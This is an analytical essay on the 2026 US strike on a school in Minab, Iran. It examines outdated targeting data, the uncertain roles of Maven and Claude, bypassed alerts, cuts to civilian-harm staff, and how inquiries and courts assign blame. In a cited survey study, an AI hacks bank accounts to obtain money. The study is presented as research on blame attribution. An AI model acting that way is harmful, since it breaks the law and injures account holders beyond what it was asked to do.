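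An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 and, Bloomberg reports, recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. A US official went further, telling AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school but that the discovery did not spread far enough between agencies. A change such as a new fence would have justified another look at the site, but identifying the building as a school should have taken it off the target list.

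In a letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence "warned that it should be removed". This goes further than Bloomberg and AP, neither of which reports that the analyst recommended removing it. Kaine also writes that the military kept revalidating the site as a target after 2019. If so, several people had the chance to correct the record long before there was any time pressure.

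### The last days before the war

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which Bloomberg's sources said left staff less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, adds that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly beforehand, so staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. General Caine's statement that planning had taken months or years can still be true, because much of the list was old and it was the final check that was rushed.

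Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who say that senior commanders bypassed alerts, carried on some target records, that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

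Analysts had started to update the old records but did not finish in time. They began with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites largely unverified (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). That order made military sense because a missile launcher can move within hours, but the use of a building can also change.

It is unclear whether the commander who approved the Minab strike saw an alert about that record. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If hundreds of records carried the same alert, it would have done little to help commanders identify which ones were wrong, but it would have been a good reason to doubt the whole list.

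The Pentagon had also dismantled much of an extra safeguard, the teams that work to reduce civilian harm. Hegseth cut their staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, Bloomberg reports. The command later refilled a few of the posts, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve the team.

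Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts ended the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists. He also said people there knew before the cuts that the lists were out of date.

Even without this team, many people handled the target, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military label stayed high at every stage.

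Several reviews protect against a mistake only if the reviewers look at different evidence. Suppose six people review a target, and each has a one-in-three chance of spotting the mistake by looking at something new:

chance that all six miss it = (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09

The mistake gets past all six reviews about 9% of the time. But if all six reviewers read only the same database entry, the last five reviews add almost nothing to the first. The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are supposed to use newer imagery to update old DIA data, and that Central Command is supposed to check whatever it receives. So, at least on paper, people at more than one stage had a duty to look beyond the entry.

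### The morning of 28 February

Saturday is a school day in Iran. According to AP's reconstruction, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff at the school, Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree"), decided to send the children home and began phoning parents. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

Iranian authorities said the first strikes near the school came at about 10:45, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Some children had already left. A father who lived nearby collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

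Accounts vary on how many missiles hit the school. Newswav reports that satellite images showed at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school. Bloomberg says two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds. A UN fact-finding mission also counted two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AP could not verify the number.

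The death toll is uncertain too. Iran shut down the internet that day, kept most foreign journalists out and published no list of names. In March, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Other counts include adults.

| Who counted | Total killed | Children | Reported by |
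|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 to 168 | At least 123 | AP |
| Iranian officials in March | At least 175 | "Most" | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |

Much of the disagreement about the death toll probably comes from different uses of the number 168. AP reports that state media gave 168 as the total, and Iran's footballers wore the number on their jackets when they arrived at the World Cup. CNN reports that state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. If 168 was the total, the figure of 182 counts some adults twice. Airwars has the best evidence because it spent months establishing the names of 157 of the dead, including 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child.

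### What Maven and Claude did

Bloomberg's sources said staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it was later among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes.

EconoTimes takes this to mean that Maven recommended the site. But Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said in March that they thought the compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

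Both could be right, since people may have chosen the compound years earlier and Maven may then have ranked it highly enough for US forces to strike it on the first day. In that case the software did not find the target but may have affected the timing of the strike. Bloomberg's wording doesn't make clear whether Maven ranked the site or displayed a choice staff had already made.

Claude's role is even less clear. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is close to the total number struck and hard to reconcile with either description. None of these accounts, nor those in Defense One and Military Times, establishes what Claude did with the Minab record, or whether it processed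 it at all.

The best evidence that people trusted the software too much is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on a target, according to Bloomberg's sources. Maven apparently did not make this check, and it is unclear why the staff expected it to. If they looked less carefully because no warning came, that was automation bias, specifically an error of omission.

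Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. An analyst could still misread a blank space on the screen, even if the contract settles who must keep the data accurate.

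After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence on a target for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This shows that such a check could be built within months, but not that it would have flagged the school.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. Bloomberg describes staff waiting for a warning that Maven did not give, while CNN reports that the targeting platform did give warnings and senior commanders bypassed them. The two outlets may be describing different people using different systems. Perhaps the database held the alerts but Maven's users did not see them, although nobody has reported this.

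The remedy depends on which error occurred. If staff wrongly assumed that Maven checked the age of its data, training and a clearer display should help. If commanders saw correct warnings and went ahead anyway, another warning might not have changed their decision. In that case they relied on the software too little, so the error would not be automation bias. It would resemble algorithm aversion, except that their reported motive was haste rather than distrust.

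Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the original mistake, because it can take in far more information than people, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system told to search. But he also reports that reviewers normally asked for a detailed computer comparison of images only after noticing an anomaly themselves. At Minab, they would have had to doubt the label before using the tool that might have corrected it.

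### Nine months of blame

President Trump at first blamed Iran, saying on 7 March, "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran." Two days later he suggested that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk, although Iran has none (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, Trump based his claim on an early CIA assessment that the missile was Iranian, which the agency's analysts or others in government dismissed almost immediately. Reuters had already reported on 5 March that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible.

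Officials who discussed the preliminary findings told The New York Times on 11 March that they considered the error a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Another official called it "colossal negligence" in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*. A week later, Albergotti also reported that humans were at fault.

These early statements deserve less weight than what investigators told Bloomberg in September. The officials spoke before the inquiry had finished, and several of Albergotti's sources were explaining how the military usually picks targets. The March and September accounts can still both be true, because software can work as its makers intended while the people using it expect too much of it.

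On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked in a letter whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified the result, Military Times reports. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar letter days earlier. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former director of intelligence at Central Command, said that month that a commander would ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer".

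The inquiry moved slowly. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April, but the command kept the report for further review. In May the command's head, Admiral Cooper, promised Congress transparency. He also testified that the school stood on an active Guard missile base, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Most other accounts describe a naval base next door and a school with its own wall and entrances. At a hearing that month, Representative Adam Smith objected that the military had acknowledged such mistakes quickly in the past, Common Dreams reports. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, for example, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

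Trump kept changing his account of the strike. In June he said that "mistakes are made" and "war is nasty", but also that he didn't think the United States had hit the school. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been to blame. In the same interview he suggested, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated".

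The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His ignorance is plausible because the work took place on classified military networks. Anthropic therefore could not tell the public whether Claude, a model inside Maven, had helped to prepare the strike.

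CNN then reported that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the last stage of the military's damage assessment. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. It finished the first two within a week, and they indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, DIA analysts usually go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One of CNN's sources called the lack of a third stage "damage control". A year earlier, the White House had been furious when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

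A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage. This has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the faulty entry and would have been examining its own mistake. It explains less well why Central Command, which carried out the strike, restricted access to the investigators' interviews. Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped commanders who were still striking Iran avoid similar errors.

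On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission ruled out an accidental hit during an attack on the base and concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building. The mission found that the United States had acted recklessly, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. This does not mean that anyone knew children were inside.

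Press reports differ on which crime the mission named. Anzalone quotes it as naming the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes it as naming a separate crime, directing an attack at a civilian object. Accounts of the intelligence also differ. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. In their published accounts of the error, American officials have described an old entry for a naval facility and have not mentioned a commander.

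David Petraeus, a retired general who led Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very likely right, and almost everyone who has spoken about the strike agrees. But a person's approval settles little, because whoever approves a target may still have relied on a wrong label, the absence of a warning or colleagues who had checked nothing.

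By then the report had become a political issue. More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 8 October about civilian deaths in Iran. A week later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times also ran the article, under the title *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was still going on, but officials had told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months.

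In November Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. According to the Iranian agency Mehr News, he argued that Hegseth had dismantled rules meant to protect civilians and that this had led to the deaths in Minab. Trump defended Hegseth. By 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay by continuing to call the report unfinished.

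### Would it have happened anyway?

One way to test each explanation is to ask whether the missiles would still have hit the school if that one factor had been absent and everything else had been the same. By this test, the strike can have more than one cause, because several people could each have stopped it.

| Factor removed | Would the strike still have happened? | What the public record does not answer |
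|---|---|---|
| The wrong entry in the DIA's database | Almost certainly not | Whether intelligence about a commander also played a part |
| The missing link between the analyst's tool and the database | Probably not, if the note called the building a school | What the note said |
| The decision to bypass warnings | Cannot tell | Whether an alert covered this record, and what a new check would have found |
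| The cuts to civilian-protection staff | Cannot tell | Whether planners would have consulted a full team |
| The demand for a large, fast opening assault | Cannot tell | How long anyone spent on this target |
| Maven | Probably yes | Whether Maven ranked the site, and whether staff skipped checks because of it |

Military experts told Albergotti that the United States would have removed the target from its list if anyone had identified it as a school, and no official has suggested that commanders wanted to hit a school.

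Heeding the warnings would have led to another check, but that check might have failed too. The Decoder reports that staff had reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. Officials cited by Bloomberg said there was clear evidence that the building's purpose had changed, whereas Albergotti describes the changes in the images as subtle. Painted walls and a football pitch do not seem very subtle, although a military base can have a pitch too. A check that included a web search would have been much more likely to succeed. Bryant told The Intercept that staff should treat an agency's image and label as only a starting point, and look for other evidence and for signs of civilians as close to the time of the strike as possible.

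The demand for speed explains at most part of the mistake. In the earlier example, a headquarters with 20 review posts had 480 hours of review a day. It could spend 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in about half a day, or four hours on each in just over eight days. If Central Command had that many reviewers, a few days were enough for a short fresh look at every target, but not for a thorough investigation. Hurry may explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end, but it cannot explain why the entry had been wrong for about nine years.

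If a full civilian-harm team of ten had split 1,000 targets evenly over three 12-hour days, each person would have had about 22 minutes per target. The team could have started with buildings close to homes and shops, or begun months earlier. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether the team's checks, which include mapping the surrounding civilian area, would have raised doubts about the site. Restoring the ten posts would have achieved nothing if planners had still left the team out.

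A precedent from 1999 suggests that the strike could have happened without Maven. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The American strike killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that maintenance of the CIA's databases had suffered because its staff were stretched too thin.

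The comparison with Belgrade does not completely rule out Maven as a cause. Without Maven, Central Command might have prepared a shorter list of targets for the first day, though the Guard's navy was such a high priority that the Minab base would probably have stayed on it. The staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence might also have checked the site themselves if they had not had the software. But the military planners in 1999 had no such software, and they assumed that the CIA had verified the building.

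## How inquiries, courts and the public divide the blame

Several people could have stopped the strike on the Minab school. To decide whether any of them deserves punishment, a court would ask what each person knew, what they could have checked and what they intended. Military inquiries ask similar questions but seldom find a crime. In experiments, members of the public blame a person less as machines do more, but they rarely clear the person of all blame.

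### A two-minute check

Suppose targeting software recommends a strike on a warehouse, which it labels a rocket store. The label comes from a three-year-old database entry, and the rockets are no longer there. The target folder also holds a photograph, taken last week, of sofas on the loading dock. A major reads the summary page, sees no warning from the no-strike list and approves the strike after two minutes. The strike kills eleven furniture workers. Her commander, a colonel, had ordered the staff to get through 200 targets a day, and he knew from a recent audit that one in ten of the software's recommendations was wrong.

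The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, so it would not help assign blame here. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend it so that one named person in the chain of command is accountable for each strike that such software helped select. The ordinary laws of war do apply to the major and the colonel, as they would if a human analyst had recommended the warehouse.

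Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the Israeli army's reported use of these systems and argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They dispute the common view that it only helps a person decide, and argue that it can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally important decisions. If so, the major's approval doesn't reliably show who chose the warehouse. But she was free to refuse and had the means to find the mistake, so the legal questions still start with her.

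### Everything feasible

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but according to Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the rule is probably also customary law, which binds countries even without a treaty. Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf defines it more precisely, considering a check feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or targets that escape.

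Reading the rest of the folder might have taken the major ten minutes. The warehouse was not going to move, so the delay would have mattered little, and she should have read it. But at 200 targets a day, ten extra minutes for each adds about 33 hours of work, more than she could have done alone. The colonel could have found four or five more reviewers or reduced the number of targets per day. Since the duty covers those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, he probably broke it too.

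Wolf also extends the duty to choices that people make long before anyone opens a folder. What matters for civilians is how many mistakes get through:

wrong targets approved = targets proposed × share wrong × (1 − share of mistakes that reviewers catch)

If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of the mistakes will still approve 40 wrong targets. Catching 80% would halve that number, and so would halving the software's error rate. An army that tells its officers to be more careful but doesn't improve the software has taken only one of the available precautions.

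Another of these early choices is the threshold above which the software lists someone as a target. Wolf imagines a system in which people who show every suspicious feature are militants 99% of the time, but only half of all militants show every feature. With a lower threshold, the software finds more militants but also wrongly lists more civilians. The person who sets the threshold is making a decision about verification, but may never see a target's name.

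Wolf's balancing requires armies to measure how often their software is wrong. If 200 of 1,000 proposals are mistaken, a precaution that halves the error rate removes 100 mistakes. If only ten are mistaken, it removes five, and an army might reasonably decide that a long delay is not worth it. Wolf also sees no inherent reason for software to make more mistakes than people, so the duty might require a slower manual method in one war and the software in another.

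### The reasonable commander

Courts are supposed to judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same circumstances from the information available at the time, not with hindsight. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that proportionality should be judged from the viewpoint of a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the information he or she had.

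By that standard, the photograph of the sofas counts against the major even though she never looked at it. If it had been in another agency's files, as the analyst's note about the Minab site was, she would have a much better defence. Her superiors might not, because, as Wolf points out, the same tribunal said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets.

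Software could make this standard stricter. An officer in 1999 could not search every file on a building in a morning, but one who can do so in seconds may have no excuse for not trying. Software could also loosen the standard, because if nearly every officer approves targets in two minutes, a court that looks to normal practice may come to regard two minutes as reasonable.

### Intent and recklessness

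Failing to verify a target breaks the law of war but is not in itself a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show that the major intentionally directed an attack against civilians or civilian objects. She honestly believed the warehouse held rockets, so she is very probably not guilty.

The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted a lower standard, recklessness, for the crime of attacking civilians. According to Devitt (2022), a researcher on military ethics, a reckless person can foresee the harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person does not consider that harm is likely. The major seems negligent. If she had seen the sofas and approved the strike anyway, she would have been reckless. A two-minute check is consistent with both, so investigators would need to know which pages she opened.

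The colonel has a weaker excuse, because the audit had told him how often the software was wrong. If his staff approve 100 recommendations with no real check, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that at least one target is wrong is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997

The commander could be practically certain that his staff would strike a wrong building without knowing which one. But prosecutors normally have to prove a crime in a particular attack, and he knew of a one-in-ten risk that the warehouse was the wrong target. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether running that risk is reckless. Considering each strike alone, as officers also do when they assess proportionality, seems odder the more targets a commander approves this way.

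The choice of standard can change what an inquiry concludes. The UN mission on Minab relied on recklessness, and it could hardly have reached its conclusion from the same evidence if it had needed to prove that the attackers wanted to hit civilians.

### Commanders and states

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Because it requires a crime by a subordinate, a subordinate's honest mistake can protect superiors from liability. If the major was only careless, she committed no crime, and the colonel cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. Prosecutors would have to charge him over his own orders, and they would again struggle to prove intent.

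Officers also use the phrase for a broader duty. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship's crew negligently causes a collision. The Navy relieves her of command because a captain must build a crew that can act responsibly without her. A commander who fails this duty can lose her career without anyone proving a crime, but she can't be imprisoned for it. The colonel would probably fail this standard, since he set a pace that left little time for checking and knew how often the software was wrong.

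In theory, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under international law, a country is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty, and it owes reparation when they break the rules. The software doesn't change this, because an officer used it on the country's behalf. The families of the eleven workers would have a good claim that the army failed to do everything feasible, but they would have trouble finding a court to hear it. Countries are generally immune from such claims in one another's courts and can often decline the authority of international courts. As a result, the armed forces themselves usually decide who was at fault.

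### Kunduz: sixteen people disciplined

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Doctors Without Borders (MSF), and killed 42 people. The crew meant to hit an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away, according to a summary by US Central Command (CENTCOM). No AI recommendation appears in the published findings.

The inquiry into the Kunduz hospital strike spread the blame across communications failures, equipment failures and human error, made worse by the stress of combat, according to *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016). A news report preserved by News Sniffer mentions a failed satellite radio signal, an early take-off that left the crew badly prepared, and tired troops on the ground. Press Herald reported that the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew did not have access to it. MSF had given commanders the coordinates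 well beforehand, and phoned and emailed them during the attack to beg them to stop, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016).

General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that none of them knew they were striking a hospital. He concluded that this ruled out a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts", according to the official report (KPBS, 2016). MSF had called the attack a war crime. The military disciplined 16 people administratively, which can mean a reprimand or the loss of a command, and brought no criminal charges.

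Votel's reasoning fits the major's case well, since she too made a mistake about what was in a building. It is less convincing as a complete answer at Kunduz, because someone may have knowingly taken an unjustified risk even if nobody intended to hit a hospital. Sending a crew into a city without the no-strike list could be such a risk. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, prosecutors would have had to consider that possibility as well.

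### Kabul: nobody punished

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker whom the strike team had mistaken for a terrorist, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and was outside the chain of command that had planned it. His full report is classified, but according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), he attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

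CBS News reported that Said found no violation of law and no negligence, and that he called the strike an honest mistake. His published findings do not blame faulty equipment. The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* reports that he recommended no discipline but left the decision to commanders. In December 2021 Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, accepted the commanders' advice not to punish anyone.

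Blame for the strike depends heavily on what counts as available information. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody on the team noticed. Said told reporters that he had spent weeks on footage that the team had to judge within hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He was right not to expect people watching live to see everything he could find by replaying it. The major has less of an excuse, because a still photograph in a folder remains available to check.

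The Kabul strike also shows why a review should not be judged by its length. The Intercept (2021) reported that the team watched Ahmadi for eight hours, and criticised the evidence for the strike as extremely thin. People with confirmation bias notice what fits an existing belief and overlook what does not, so eight hours of watching gives them plenty to misread. Twenty minutes with the warehouse folder would have helped the major only if she had been looking for signs that the label was wrong.

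Devitt, drawing on the political scientist Neta Crawford, writes that armed forces typically blame individuals rather than processes when they kill too many civilians. The Kabul review, by contrast, blamed the process. It described bias and poor communication as failures of the whole team, and no member was held accountable. That may be fair to the team, but it overlooks the people who designed the process. CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in war, responded by calling for changes to American targeting policy.

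### Al-Qaim: no record of whether AI was used

An American missile killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, in al-Qaim, Iraq, one night in February 2024, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). He had stepped out of his home after hearing noise overhead, and the missile hit a car beside him. US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets.

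Moore acknowledged using AI in that night's strikes, and the Pentagon eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. From these two official statements, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, concludes that this appears to be the first time any military has acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. The conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence, because no official has said that AI helped to select this car.

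Central Command first told the reporters that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements could be true if nobody recorded where the target came from, because the investigation could then have found no indication of AI even if it had been used. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, reports that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

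Jessica Dorsey, who co-wrote the article on decision-support systems, told The Independent that the second answer implied the military was not keeping records of how it assessed targets. A more innocent explanation is that the spokesperson did not know exactly which strikes Moore meant. But with a decent record, the spokesperson could have answered the question about AI without interpreting Moore's remark. Such a record is clearly possible, because the agency that runs Maven's image analysis later created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products, according to Airwars.

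The military therefore neither blamed nor cleared the equipment, but it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm, and said the force had followed its rules of engagement. The reports mention no punishment. Al-Rawi's family received a two-line letter of condolence and, according to his brother, no money.

Even if AI helped to pick the car, it may not have caused the mistake. If the car was a lawful target and al-Rawi walked up to it shortly before the missile hit, the software's recommendation was correct and the fault, if there was one, lay in the check for bystanders. An inquiry that asked only whether the military had used AI would miss this possibility.

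### Too little blame, or too much on one person

Some philosophers fear that nobody will be to blame when machines cause harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what such a machine will do, so it seems unfair to hold either responsible for the harm it causes. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Smith, 2022) illustrates the problem with a drone that is clearing a room and classifies someone inside as a combatant in a split second. If the drone is wrong, its commander may have had no chance to intervene.

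The argument is weaker for decision-support software, because a person can refuse the recommendation, but it regains some force when that person has no practical way to find the mistake. According to Devitt, people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and decided freely, though she does not excuse those who kept themselves uninformed. The major could have known about the sofas, so she deserves some blame. If the folder had contained only a 94% score and an old label, she would deserve much less, and investigators would have to look further up the chain of command.

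The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, which she called the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. Devitt expects this to happen in war. She thinks society will probably punish operators because it wants someone to answer for the deaths, while those who built and deployed the software may escape punishment.

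The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone can be reconciled, because the first concerns who deserves blame and the second concerns who gets it. An operator may be blamed for a strike even if nobody fully deserves the blame.

Neither idea describes the military inquiries very well. Nobody took the blame for Kabul, but that happened without an unpredictable learning machine. The operators were not a crumple zone either, since they escaped punishment along with their superiors, as the crew of the Vincennes had. Kunduz comes closer to Elish's account because the military disciplined people, although it also openly blamed equipment and process. Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. Kabul supports him by showing that an institution can produce such a gap without AI.

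### What a log can and cannot do

Filler also argues that software can make blame easier to trace. People in combat have always made decisions for reasons that outsiders could not see and that they remembered badly, but a computer can record what information an officer had and which options were rejected. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, wants such documentation to cover a system's whole life, including the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers. She also wants it to be open to independent review.

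This is a good reply to the claim that AI inevitably hides who did what. In the warehouse case, a log could show that the major opened one page out of nine, which would be better evidence than her memory of whether she was careless or reckless. But Filler warns that being able to trace a decision is different from holding someone to account for it. Even a perfect log would not have helped al-Rawi's family if it had stayed in a classified archive.

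A badly designed log could also create a moral crumple zone. If it records the major's two minutes but not the colonel's quota, the audit or the threshold that someone else chose, investigators will find far more evidence against her than against anyone else. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to name one accountable person for each strike carries the same risk. They would also require careful review of every AI-generated target, but unless commanders provide enough staff and time, the rule won't protect the named officer and will mainly determine in advance who is punished.

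Smith proposes dividing responsibility among people in different forms instead of treating it as all or nothing. An army could make a contractor pay compensation, damage a commander's career prospects and keep criminal liability for others. To choose a fair division, he uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people agree on the rules without knowing whether they will be the executive, the general or the young lieutenant. They would reject rules that punish only lieutenants, because they might be the lieutenant, and rules that let lieutenants off entirely, because they might be the general who would then answer for the lieutenants' carelessness.

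In the warehouse case, this might mean a reprimand for the major, loss of command for the colonel, and compensation from the state, with the company paying a share if it had exaggerated the software's accuracy. That seems fairer than punishing only the major or punishing nobody. But it would be difficult to introduce, because the executives and generals who would have to agree to it know that their own positions could expose them to blame.

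### Whom the public blames

Experiments give some evidence on whether people shift blame from humans to machines. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents blamed a drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the machine did more of the work. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed, so greater trust does not seem to explain why they blamed the operator less.

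Lower blame on the operator is consistent with a responsibility gap, but it may also be fair, since an operator who controls less of a strike should get less of the blame. To show a gap, researchers would have to find that blame on the operator fell without rising for the people who built the drone or decided to use it.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured how much people blame a user and an AI system in a story about crime rather than war. The user asks the AI for money, and it gets the money by hacking into bank accounts. About 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of the story and rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

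| Who chose what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI | Size of the gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

The d in the last column is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by how much that gap varied across participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. In an earlier experiment, 50 people read only the middle version and rated the user 45.0 and the AI 78.4 on average (d = 0.66).

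These results partly support both theories. Participants blamed the user 37 points less when the AI chose the method, and much of the blame went instead to software, which cannot pay compensation or go to prison. But they still gave the user about 49 points of blame when the user had chosen neither the goal nor the crime, which looks rather like a moral crumple zone. Giving the AI control of the goal as well as the method made almost no further difference to the user's blame.

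With targeting software the order is reversed, since the software recommends and the person acts. Carro and Lagnado tested something similar by swapping the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role, even when both had done the same thing. On this evidence, an officer who approves a strike on a program's advice would keep most of the blame, while an operator watching an autonomous drone would escape much of it. At least in public opinion, the moral crumple zone is therefore the more likely problem for decision-support systems, and the responsibility gap is more likely for autonomous weapons.

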